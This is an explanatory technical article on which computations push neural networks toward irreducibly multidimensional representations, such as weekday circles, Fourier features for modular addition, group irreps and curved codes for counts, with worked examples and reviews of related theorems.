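# Which computations should push neural networks toward irreducible multidimensional representations

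## What makes a representation irreducibly multidimensional

A multidimensional representation is a pattern of activity inside a neural network in which two or more numbers jointly express one property of the input. The standard example is the day of the week. In several language models, the internal states for Monday through Sunday lie around a circle in calendar order, and locating a point on a circle takes two coordinates. Researchers have also reported helices and rippling curves for positions in a text.

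Counting days around a week seems to need an irreducibly multidimensional representation, such as a circle, while a single number seems enough to register that a text is about dogs. Which computations need more than one dimension, and why, is not yet fully understood. The answer matters for interpretability because the field's most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few individual directions from a large learned dictionary, and a circle has no preferred directions.

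### Activations, features and linear readouts

At each layer, a network's state is a list of numbers called activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called activation space. Circles and lines inside a network are shapes that these points form as the input varies. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, written as a function from inputs to a vector of one or more numbers. For example, the positivity of a review can be given by one number, and the location of a city by two.

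The best-known account of how networks store features is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split it into two requirements. One concerns storage. If the features of a text *ℓ* have values $z_1(\ell), \dots, z_m(\ell)$, the activations must be a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

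$$f(\ell) = \sum_i z_i(\ell)\, a_i$$

The other requirement is that each feature has a second vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activations gives $z_i(\ell)$ to within a small error. Taking this inner product is called a linear readout. It matters because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the current activations, so the next layer can get anything a linear readout can extract in one step.

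A network can store features linearly even when linear readouts can't recover them. Suppose it stores *m* features, of which at most *k* are active on any one input. With an arbitrary decoder, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m/k*) is enough to recover them all. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need roughly *k*² log *m* dimensions. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is called superposition. Linear readouts work in superposition because each readout vector is nearly perpendicular to the storage vectors of all the other features, although the storage vectors may overlap heavily with one another.

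All of this assumes that a feature is one number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) questioned that assumption, and its definitions have become the usual starting point.

### When a feature splits into smaller ones

Anyone can staple two numbers together and call the pair a two-dimensional feature, so the definition has to exclude pairs that are really two features side by side. Engels and colleagues do this by looking for a change of axes that pulls the feature apart. Take a feature **f** with $d_f$ dimensions, rotate it, shift it, and cut the resulting coordinates into two groups:

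$$\mathbf{f} \mapsto R\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b})$$

The inputs on which the feature is active give a probability distribution *p*(**a**, **b**). The feature is reducible if some choice of *R* and **c** gives this distribution either of two forms. It may be separable, meaning that the groups are statistically independent, $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Or it may be a mixture:

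$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

Here δ(**b**) puts all its weight on **b** = 0, *w* lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the two parts never overlap. So for a fraction *w* of the inputs, the feature uses only the **a** coordinates. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of a separable pair, although they are only roughly independent for towns, which are confined to land. A one-hot code for dog breeds, which has one coordinate per breed, exactly one of which is on at a time, is a mixture. A circle with points all the way around is neither separable nor a mixture. If a point on the unit circle has horizontal coordinate *x*, its vertical coordinate must be $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ or $-\sqrt{1-x^2}$, so each coordinate determines the other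 up to sign, and this remains true however the axes are rotated. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points, so no direction is constant across a substantial part of the data. The definition of separability requires full independence because the two coordinates of a uniform circle are uncorrelated even though they are dependent.

Real activations are noisy and never satisfy such conditions exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replace each condition with a number. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation and split can achieve:

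$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

Mutual information measures how many bits of information one group of coordinates provides about the other. It is zero when the groups are independent, so a low index means the feature is easily separable. In two dimensions, the mutual information is estimated at each of 1,000 angles.

For mixtures they use the ε-mixture index. Let $u = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$ be a weighted sum of the feature's coordinates plus a constant, and let $u_{\mathrm{rms}}$ be the root mean square of *u* over the inputs on which the feature is active. Then

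$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\left(|u| < \epsilon\, u_{\mathrm{rms}}\right)$$

The index is the largest share of points that can fit inside a flat band cutting through the cloud of points. The vector **v** sets the band's tilt, *c* sets its position, and its half-width is a fraction ε of the root-mean-square distance of the points from its middle. A high index suggests a mixture, because the inputs inside the band barely vary along **v**. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this literature, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses one axis for 60 per cent of its inputs and the other axis for the remaining 40. A band laid along the busier axis catches the 60 per cent, so the index is near 0.6.

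### Seven weekdays in two codes

Suppose a network must represent the seven days of the week, all equally frequent. It could give each day its own axis, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), or place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, with day *k* at (cos 2π*k*/7, sin 2π*k*/7). We set ε to 0.1, as Engels and colleagues do.

For the one-hot code, let **v** point along Monday's axis and set *c* to zero. The projection is 1 for Monday and 0 for the other six days. Its root mean square is √(1/7), about 0.38, so the band extends 0.038 on either side of zero and contains six of the seven points. No choice of **v** and *c* can put all seven in the band, because the points cannot all lie within a tenth of their own root mean square distance from its middle. The index is therefore 6/7, or 0.86.

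At ε = 0.1, a band around the line through any two corners of the heptagon contains those two points but has no room for a third. The flattest triangle that fits three corners joins three neighbours. On a heptagon of radius 1, that triangle is 0.38 high, but the band around it would be only about 0.22 wide. A third point first fits at an ε of about 0.175. The index is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29. If the points filled the whole circle evenly, the index would fall to about 0.22.

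The separability index ranks the two codes the same way. In the one-hot code, Monday's coordinate shares 0.59 bits of information with the other six, so the index is at most 0.59 bits. On the heptagon, the two coordinates share 1.95 bits even under the rotation that separates them best, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify one of seven days.

Under the strict definition, however, the heptagon is also a mixture. If we align an axis with the line through Monday and Tuesday, those two days have **b** = 0 and the other five do not, which is exactly the form the definition forbids. The same argument applies to any finite set of points in a plane, even points on a perfect circle. The weekday states that Engels and colleagues found do cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between for the plain names of the days, so the definition taken literally would exclude the field's favourite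 example. The example still counts as irreducible under the softened indices, but irreducibility then becomes a matter of degree with no natural cut-off, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree may be subjective.

A deeper limitation is that both indices measure only how points are distributed, not what the network does with them. Suppose a feature encodes the weekday as an angle around a circle, with a radius that varies between inputs. If the angle is uniform and the radius follows a Rayleigh distribution, the points form a round Gaussian cloud whose two coordinates are independent. The feature then counts as separable, even if every later layer reads the angle.

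Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition that tests use directly. It involves taking two prompts and replacing the part of one prompt's activations that lies in some subspace with the same part of the other's. If the output always switches to the other prompt's answer, the subspace carries everything the task needs. If no such subspace has just one dimension, the representation is multidimensional in a computational sense. They didn't make this their main definition because it requires choosing a task and a set of prompts, and they wanted to search a model without deciding in advance what to look for. This alternative is closer to the meaning of "irreducible" in group theory, which concerns matrices that represent operations and doesn't depend on how often points occur.

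### Linear without being one-dimensional

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that whether a circle in activation space refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on which of two claims the hypothesis is taken to mean, and that his team's earlier wording had conflated them. One claim is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense: features present together add up as vectors, and a stronger feature is the same vector made longer. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. If it failed, researchers would have to rethink how to interpret a network's weights at all, whereas most methods would still work if features were multidimensional.

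A circle passes the second test easily. Give it a plane in activation space, with perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let a weekday at angle θ and intensity *r* contribute

$$r\cos\theta\; u_1 + r\sin\theta\; u_2$$

Other features add their own vectors, ideally in directions nearly perpendicular to the plane. Doubling *r* doubles this feature's contribution without changing the angle θ, which encodes the day. A linear readout of the plane gives a multiple of *r* cos(θ − φ), where φ is an angle set by the weights. A neuron in the next layer can therefore respond to days near Wednesday, although no weighted sum gives θ itself.

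Scaling constrains the shape of the representation. Each point on the circle becomes the end of a ray from a common origin, and meaning can change only with angle. The weekday feature is consistent with this. Engels and colleagues note that its strongest direction of variation tracks intensity, which corresponds to the circle's radius, so the full object looks more like a cone.

One could also describe the same cone as infinitely many one-dimensional features, one for each ray. Olah acknowledges this but prefers the multidimensional description because of continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the named days are meaningful, and seven separate directions would capture them only awkwardly.

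A circle also shows that "dimension" can mean two things. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, is one. Its embedding dimension, the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it, is two. The gap can be wider. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, counts the characters in a line of text. The count is a single quantity, but the model's average states for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of its variance takes six dimensions.

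A standard linear test would have missed the twist in the character-count curve. A weighted sum of the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but a curve can rise steadily in one direction while turning in others, as a spiral staircase does. The extra dimensions may well matter to the computation, too. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly parallel vectors, so a readout tuned to one also responds to the next. Olah suspected that networks bend such curves through additional dimensions to keep neighbours apart. If he is right, the small leftover components that an analyst would discard as noise are part of the representation.

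### What it means for a computation to push toward a shape

Claims that a task "needs" a circle or "leads to" a curve come in three strengths, and people often cite arguments for one strength to support another.

The strongest claim is that a representation is necessary, meaning that no network of the given kind can do the task with any other. Such claims are hard to sustain without tight limits on the network. For example, a circular representation is well suited to adding days around the week, but a network with one-hot inputs can also do this with 49 neurons, each responding to a single pair of day and number of days to add and connected to the right answer. Anyone who claims that the circle is necessary has to specify what rules out this alternative.

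Economy is weaker: other solutions exist, but they take more dimensions or more neurons, or they break down under noise. Gurnee and colleagues argue this way about counts. Giving each of *N* values its own perpendicular axis is wasteful and fragile when the estimate of the count is noisy, a single axis is not expressive enough, and a curve in a few dimensions lies between. The accounting can be less obvious than it looks, though. Superposition makes one-hot codes cheaper than one full dimension per value. It may also make wide features expensive. Engels and colleagues show that a space of *d* dimensions has room for at least

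$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{C d \delta^2 / d_{\max}^2}$$

nearly perpendicular features of up to $d_{\max}$ dimensions each, where δ is the overlap one tolerates and *C* a constant. If the true capacity is close to that figure, each added dimension cuts sharply into the number of features that fit. Their upper bound is far higher, so nobody knows how steep the price is.

The remaining claim is that training from ordinary starting points on ordinary data usually produces this representation. A proof that the circle is the most efficient solution does not establish this, since gradient descent can settle on a less efficient one. Even if a circle appears in every trained network, something other than the task under study may have caused it. GPT-2, for example, has a clear weekday circle but is very bad at weekday arithmetic.

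## Why adding around a cycle calls for rotations

Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Addition that wraps around like this is called modular addition, and the length of the cycle is its modulus. A circle is the natural way to represent the numbers being added, given one assumption about how a network adds.

### From "add k" to a rotation

Let the cycle have *n* values, from 0 to *n* − 1, and let *h*(*x*) be the code for *x*, a list of numbers. Assume that adding *k* is a linear operation on the code. For each *k* there is then one fixed matrix, the same for every starting value, such that

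$$h(x+k) = M_k\, h(x)$$

A layer could do this with a single set of weights. Adding *j* and then *k* has the same effect as adding *j* + *k*, so the matrices must satisfy $M_k M_j = M_{j+k}$. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices to operations a group representation. A group is a set of operations that one can perform in turn and undo. Every matrix here is a power of $M_1$, and $M_1^n$ is the identity because *n* steps lead back to the start.

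If the code is a single number, then $M_1$ is also a number, *m*, and the only real solutions of $m^n = 1$ are 1 and −1. Every value gets the same code if *m* = 1, and if *m* = −1 the code alternates between two numbers, which only separates odd values from even ones. Biases, the constants that a layer can add to its output, don't help. If each step also adds a constant *t*, then *m* = 1 requires *nt* = 0, so *t* = 0, and with *m* = −1 two steps still lead back to the start.

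In two dimensions, a suitable choice of axes turns any matrix whose *n*th power is the identity into a rotation or a reflection. A reflection undoes itself after two steps. A cycle longer than two therefore needs a rotation, by *f*/*n* of a full turn per step, where the whole number *f* is the frequency. Up to its size and starting angle, the code is

$$h(x) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi f x}{n},\; \sin\frac{2\pi f x}{n}\right)$$

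This pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature. Codes with more dimensions split into pieces of the same kind, the irreducible representations, or irreps, of the cycle. An irrep is a representation with no smaller nonzero subspace that all the matrices preserve. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these irreps with complex numbers. In that description, multiplying by one complex number rotates a plane, and every irrep of a cycle is one-dimensional. Activations and weights are real, however, so each complex frequency comes with its mirror image, and the two together make a plane. The only exceptions are frequency 0 and, if *n* is even, frequency *n*/2, which are their own mirror images and give the one-dimensional cases *m* = 1 and *m* = −1.

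For the twelve hours of a clock the full list is short:

| Frequency | Turn per hour | Real dimensions | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30° | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 60° | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 90° | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 120° | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 150° | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 180° | 1 | 2 |

Either frequency 1 or frequency 5 is enough to distinguish all twelve hours. Frequencies 3 and 4 can also do this, but only together, which takes four dimensions instead of two.

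### Nine plus five on a clock

At frequency 1, the code for 9 o'clock is (0, −1), the point at 270°. Adding five hours rotates it by 150°, whose cosine is −0.87 and sine is 0.5. The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The 5 is usually an input too, so the network has to combine two codes. The addition formulas give the recipe:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
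$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Every term multiplies a coordinate of one code by a coordinate of the other. Weighted sums cannot multiply two inputs, so the network needs a nonlinearity. Squaring works, because (*u* + *v*)² − (*u* − *v*)² = 4*uv*. This is one reason most of the theory below concerns networks whose neurons square their inputs.

To choose an answer, the network can give each candidate *c* the score

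$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}$$

which is a linear readout of the rotated code. If *f* and *n* have no common factor, only the correct answer scores 1. The runner-up can be close, though. On the clock it scores 0.87, and on a cycle of 71 values it falls short by only 0.004. Adding up the scores from several frequencies fixes this. With all 35 frequencies of the 71-cycle, the correct answer scores 35 and every wrong one scores −0.5. One circle is enough in exact arithmetic, but several make the answer much safer.

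Addition needs a second dimension only when it wraps around. Without wrapping, each number *x* can have the code *xu*, where *u* is a fixed direction in activation space. Adding *k* then means adding the fixed vector *ku*, and the codes of two inputs add up to the code of their sum. If these codes had to return to their start after *n* steps, *nu* would have to be zero, and so would every code.

### Operations that do not commute

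Rotations of a plane commute, so turning by 30° and then by 90° gives the same result as turning by 90° and then by 30°. Many other operations don't commute. For example, swapping the first two objects in a row and then the second and third gives a different arrangement than making the same swaps in the opposite order. Multiplying single numbers can't represent this difference, because the product is the same in either order.

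There are 120 permutations of five objects, and their irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of a group's irrep dimensions add up to the number of its operations, as they do here: 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. One of the one-dimensional irreps assigns 1 to every permutation. The other assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

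One of the four-dimensional irreps comes from letting each permutation shuffle the five coordinates of a vector. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so the vectors whose coordinates sum to zero form a four-dimensional space that every shuffle preserves, and no smaller nonzero subspace of it is preserved by every shuffle. The vector (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) lies in this space and has a different rearrangement for each of the 120 permutations, so four dimensions are enough to tell them all apart. Three dimensions are not enough if permutations act on the code by fixed matrices, because only the one-dimensional irreps would fit, and these separate only odd permutations from even ones.

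*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterpart to the cosine score. Each candidate *c* gets the score tr(*R*(*a*)*R*(*b*)*R*(*c*⁻¹)), where *R*(*g*) is the matrix of operation *g* and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* is the combined operation *ab*. For a rotation of the plane by θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, so the score is again a cosine, as it was for the clock.

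### What continuity requires

A separate argument doesn't require fixed matrices, but it applies only to quantities that vary continuously, such as an angle or the time of day. Suppose a continuous code assigns a single number to each point on a circle. It takes its highest value at some point and its lowest at another. Two arcs join these points, and along each arc the code passes through every value in between. Every intermediate value occurs at least twice, so two different times of day share a code. This means no continuous one-to-one map takes a circle into a line. A closed loop in the plane avoids the problem, even if it is lopsided or its points are unevenly spaced.

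The gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension is wider for rotations of an object in three dimensions. Three numbers specify such a rotation, but a continuous one-to-one code for all of them needs at least five, by a known result in topology. Unit quaternions, a popular code with four numbers, give each rotation two codes, *q* and −*q*, and any rule for choosing between them is discontinuous somewhere. Recording where the rotation sends two perpendicular axes gives a continuous code with six numbers.

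A language model receives hours and weekdays as separate words, so its representations of them don't have to vary continuously around the cycle. Twelve hours can fit on a line, with 11 and 0 at opposite ends even though they are an hour apart.

### Two ways around the circle

A one-hot code satisfies the matrix assumption. If each hour has its own axis, a permutation matrix adds *k* hours by moving the single 1 along by *k* places. This is a twelve-dimensional group representation, so it splits into irreps. The discrete Fourier transform changes the axes to separate the code into all two lines and five planes in the table above. The one-hot code contains every circle at equal strength. The matrix argument therefore doesn't favor a circle over a one-hot code, since it determines what pieces a code has but not how many of them a network should use. The one-hot code is a mixture under the statistical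 definition.

A network can also do without linear addition on the code, as the 49-neuron lookup table for weekdays does. Morwani and colleagues build such a table from squaring neurons, two for each pair (*a*, *b*). It works for any set of answers, even one with no pattern.

A plain number line works as well if a later step subtracts *p*, the modulus, whenever *a* + *b* reaches *p*. The network can be tiny. A ReLU neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let *s* = *a* + *b* and compute

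$$r = s - p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-p+1) + p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-p)$$

Together, the two ReLU terms subtract *p* from the sum exactly when *s* is at least *p*. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, *s* = 14 and *r* = 14 − 36 + 24 = 2. Giving each candidate *c* the score 2*cr* − *c*² makes the correct answer score higher than any other by at least 1. One neuron for *s*, two for the subtraction and one that supplies a constant are enough to solve modular addition for any modulus without a circle. Meta's language model Llama appears to answer calendar questions with its own two-step method.

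A network can add around a cycle without using a circle, but the usual conditions of training favour one. The number line needs so few neurons that it would be hard to improve on if neurons were scarce. However, the weights leading out of its two subtracting neurons grow roughly as *p*². Networks usually have more neurons than they need, and training commonly penalizes large weights.

### Why small weights favour single frequencies

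Morwani and colleagues turned this preference into a theorem. In their network, each neuron adds one weight for *a* and one for *b*, squares the sum and distributes the result over the candidates:

$$f(a,b)_c = \sum_i \left(u_i[a] + v_i[b]\right)^2 w_i[c]$$

The inputs are one-hot, so the weights $u_i[a]$ are a learned code for *a*. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score, on the input pair where that gap is smallest, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Colin Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that when the loss includes a weight penalty, the margin of the solution with the lowest loss approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

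For a prime modulus *p* above 2 and at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, Morwani and colleagues prove that every network with the largest margin has the same form. Each neuron's three sets of weights are cosines of a single frequency,

$$u[a] = \lambda\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi f a}{p} + \varphi_u\right)$$

and likewise for *v* and *w*, with phases that satisfy $\varphi_u + \varphi_v = \varphi_w$. Every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

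A neuron's average contribution to the margin is largest when it uses a single frequency. The contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one each from *u*, *v* and *w*. The limit on weights applies to the sum of the squared strengths, so spreading the weights evenly over *k* frequencies divides each strength by √*k*, each product by *k*√*k*, and the sum of the *k* products by √*k*.

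By contrast, the lookup table's one-hot weights spread evenly over all frequencies. With the best rescaling of those weights, its margin is $2/(3\sqrt{3}\,p^2)$, whereas the theorem gives $\sqrt{2/27}\,/\,(\sqrt{p}\,(p-1))$ for the cosine network. At *p* = 71, the modulus in the paper's experiments, the cosine network's margin is about six times as large.

For general groups, the theorem replaces frequencies with irreps. It requires all the irreps to be real and a technical condition to hold, which it does for permutations of up to five objects. For permutations of five objects, the theorem covers networks with at least 1,190 neurons. Each neuron uses one irrep, and every irrep except the trivial one appears in the network. If the technical condition fails, each neuron still uses a single irrep, but some irreps may be missing.

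The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. It also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. This difference may matter little, since a ReLU network that Morwani and colleagues trained with the ordinary penalty came out nearly single-frequency.

The theorem predicts neurons tuned to frequencies, but not that the activations as a whole trace one visible circle. One neuron with cosine weights registers only one coordinate of a circle, and the full circle appears across a group of neurons with the same frequency and different phases. If all the frequencies are present at equal strength, with evenly spread phases, the *p* input codes are equally far from one another, just as one-hot codes are. The activations as a whole trace one visible circle only if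 some frequencies are stronger than others or the network is too narrow to use them all.

### Which frequencies training picks

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), covers the case of unequal strengths. They train the same kind of two-layer squaring network, but with squared error and very small initial weights. The inputs are more general than one-hot codes. A template vector of *p* numbers represents 0, and the same vector with its entries shifted cyclically by *a* places represents *a*. The target is the template shifted by *a* + *b* places.

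In this account, every neuron starts out dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron's direction changes much faster than its length, so it first lines up with whatever pattern best matches the remaining error. The first neuron to grow to a substantial size becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the error together until they can do no better, and the process repeats on the error that remains. Training loss therefore drops suddenly between long plateaus.

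For modular addition, the best direction for a dormant neuron is a cosine at the template's strongest frequency. Six or more active neurons at that frequency can remove it completely from the error, and the next strongest frequency then becomes the best target. Frequencies therefore appear in order of strength. The lower bound on the wait for each one grows as the inverse cube of its strength, so the bound is eight times as long for a frequency half as strong. In a trained example with *p* = 20 and a template made of three cosines with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the cosines in that order. During the early steps, such a network has a code with one or two circles.

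The derivation simplifies one step by letting a whole group of neurons become active at once. Kunin and colleagues prove that their alternating procedure matches gradient descent in the limit of tiny initial weights, but only for a much simpler kind of linear network. For modular addition, the evidence is numerical.

With one-hot inputs, every frequency has the same strength, so strength doesn't determine which one a neuron learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice to the random initial weights. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies. While the weights are small, each frequency evolves independently of the others in its neuron and of those in other neurons. Its growth rate depends on its current size and is proportional to cos *D*, where *D* is the mismatch between its input and output phases. *D* itself shrinks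 towards zero. A frequency that starts out large and well aligned grows faster, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger, until it dominates the neuron.

Since the tickets are random, a wide network ends up with neurons at every frequency and with phases spread all round the circle. He and colleagues prove what such a population computes under idealized balance, with equally many neurons at each frequency. Up to a common scale, candidate *j* gets the score

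$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[j = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,\mathbf{1}[j = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,\mathbf{1}[j = 2b]$$

with all sums taken around the cycle, where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For 9 + 5 on a cycle of 23, the correct answer 14 scores 10.5. The doubles 18 and 10 score 4.75 each, and everything else scores −1. The false peaks come from the squaring, which produces terms in *a* alone and *b* alone as well as the product that the addition formulas need. They never overtake the true peak, so larger weights make the network as confident as one likes. The paper works mainly with squaring neurons in its proofs and ReLU neurons in its experiments, which show the same single-frequency pattern.

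### From cycles to any finite group

In the paper on group composition, He and colleagues extend the result about single neurons to every finite group. They prove that when a network trains on the complete composition table from random initial weights, each neuron converges with probability one to a single irrep and its complex conjugate. Up to a constant factor, the neuron's weight for operation *g* is ⟨*y*, *R*(*g*)*x*⟩, or its real part if the irrep is complex. The matrix *R*(*g*) moves a fixed vector *x*, and the inner product gives the component of the result along a fixed direction *y*. This weight is a cosine on a cycle. Each neuron still gives only a one-dimensional view of a larger irrep, so it takes multiple neurons to cover the whole irrep.

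In networks trained on permutations of four objects, larger irreps took up more of the neurons, even though the quantity that training increases can reach higher values on the smallest ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the starting point. An irrep of dimension *d* accounts for *d*² of the independent patterns that the weights can form, so random weights contain more of a larger irrep to begin with. For permutations of five objects, the six-dimensional irrep starts with 36 of the 120 patterns, and each one-dimensional irrep starts with one. If irreps compete in the same way there, networks will mostly learn features with more dimensions than the task requires.

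To reach this generality, the proof assumes a stylized training procedure. The procedure trains the directions of the weights first, with the output scale small and fixed, and then trains the scale. It also replaces the loss with an approximation that is good while the outputs are small. This approximation is proven to track the true loss over any fixed length of training if the scale is small enough, but the convergence result is about the limit of infinite training, which that guarantee doesn't cover. The proof that the trained network gets every answer right applies only to commutative groups, and the support for other groups is experimental.

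### What stays unproved for large models

A language model lacks almost every property of these networks that the proofs rely on. It has many layers and attention, and its codes for words also serve thousands of other purposes. It never trains on a complete table of day-of-the-week sums, and calendar arithmetic is a tiny part of its training text. Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is its restriction to two layers, and they leave non-commuting operations for later work.

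The margin theorem's use of squaring neurons matters because they easily supply the products that rotation requires and have no threshold. Without a threshold, the networks the theorem compares cannot include the four-neuron solution that adds and then subtracts *p*. ReLU neurons do have a threshold, but small ReLU networks still learn single frequencies when the whole task is addition around one cycle and the inputs are one-hot. A language model, however, needs ordinary addition for many other purposes, and once it has that, handling a week or a year takes only one more step. No theorem yet establishes whether training would then build a rotation as well.

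## Why telling many values of a quantity apart calls for a curve

Character counts and years don't wrap around, so the argument for rotations doesn't apply to them. A network can give each value its own point on a straight line in activation space, which takes one dimension and makes addition easy. The line becomes a problem when a later part of the network has to respond to one value, such as 37, and not to 36 or 38.

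### What a linear readout gets from a line

Suppose the code for the value *x* is *xu* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are fixed vectors. A linear readout with weights *w* gives

$$w\cdot(xu+v) = (w\cdot u)\,x + w\cdot v$$

With suitable weights, the readout estimates the value, and a threshold separates values above 37 from values below. But the readout can only rise, fall or stay constant along the whole line, so it can't peak at 37. Adding a ReLU doesn't help, because the neuron then responds to every value on one side of its threshold.

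A linear readout can be highest at one value, such as 37, only if the code for that value lies farther in some direction than the codes for all the others. Only the two end points of a straight line meet this condition, but every point on a circle does, and the readout *r* cos(θ − φ) peaks at the value at angle φ. An arc of a parabola also works, as does any other plane curve that keeps bending the same way. Having a linear readout peak at any chosen value therefore requires a second dimension, but not a closed loop.

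### Picking the nearest value

An output layer has an easier job. It gives every candidate a score, and the right candidate only has to beat the others. If the activations contain the plain number *x*, candidate *i* can have the weight *i* and the bias −*i*²/2:

$$s_i(x) = i\,x - \frac{i^2}{2} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-i)^2}{2}$$

The term *x*²/2 is the same for all candidates, so the candidate nearest to *x* scores highest. For *x* = 37, candidate 37 scores 684.5 and its two neighbours score 684. The score for 37 keeps rising as *x* grows, but above 37.5 the score for 38 is higher. The four-neuron solution to modular addition chose its answer the same way.

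Without biases the scores are *ix*, and the largest candidate wins for every positive *x*. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain the general rule in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, and credit it to David Demeter and colleagues. In an output layer without biases, a candidate can never win if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In one dimension the hull is an interval, so only the candidates at its two ends can win. In two dimensions any number of weight vectors can be the corners of a polygon, so every candidate can win for some input.

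A bias is a weight on an input that always equals 1. Counting that input, candidate *i* has the weight vector (*i*, −*i*²/2). These vectors lie on a parabola, so each is a corner of their convex hull. This lets the output layer tell apart values that are represented along a straight line.

If the output layer has no biases, the activations must supply the constant input. The offset *v* does this if it points in a different direction from *u*. The codes still lie on a straight line, but the line doesn't pass through the origin, so writing the codes as vectors takes two coordinates.

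Storing the constant in the activations helps when their intensity varies. If the activations double while the biases stay fixed, 37 reads as 74. A constant stored in the activations doubles along with the value, so their ratio still identifies 37.

Full-sized output layers usually have enough dimensions for every candidate to be able to score highest. Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models and 143 translation models, each with hundreds of dimensions. Only 13 models, all of them translation models, had candidates that could never score highest, and most of those candidates were rare fragments of text. The limit affects a network when it uses only one or two of its dimensions to represent a quantity with many values.

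### Margins for a hundred values

The correct value's score must also exceed the others by enough that noise doesn't change which is highest. If the values 0 to 99 are spaced evenly around a circle of radius *r* and the codes themselves are the readout weights, the scores are cosines, as they were for the clock, multiplied by *r*². Neighbouring values are 3.6 degrees apart, so the highest score exceeds the next highest by *r*²(1 − cos 3.6°), or about 0.002*r*². For *N* values the gap is roughly 20*r*²/*N*², so doubling the number of values cuts it to a quarter.

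A line gives a smaller gap than a circle, even with biases. If the codes run from −*r* to *r* and the weights stay in the same range, neighbours are 2*r*/99 apart, and the gap is half the square of that distance, about 0.0002*r*². A circle of radius *r* is π times as long as this line, so neighbours on it can be about π times as far apart, which makes the gap about π² times as large.

Layer normalization makes matters worse for the line. Most transformers apply this step before each layer reads the activations. It subtracts their mean and rescales them to a fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, put it to use in a code for numbers called the layer-norm hash:

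$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}$$

The negative copies make the mean zero. The rescaling bends the line into an arc, on which *x* sits at the angle whose tangent is *x*. The inner product of two such codes is 1 only if the numbers are equal, so in exact arithmetic the code tells any two numbers apart. In practice, large numbers lie very close together at one end of the arc. The codes for 98 and 99 are 0.006 degrees apart, and their inner product is only about 5 billionths less than 1. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) guarantees only that this difference is at least 1/(4(*T*² + 1)²) for different numbers up to *T*.

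Centring the line and choosing the best constant raises the smallest gap for 100 values to about 0.00005, which is still only 1/38 of the circle's. No constant removes the limit, because a straight line of any length covers at most half a turn after rescaling.

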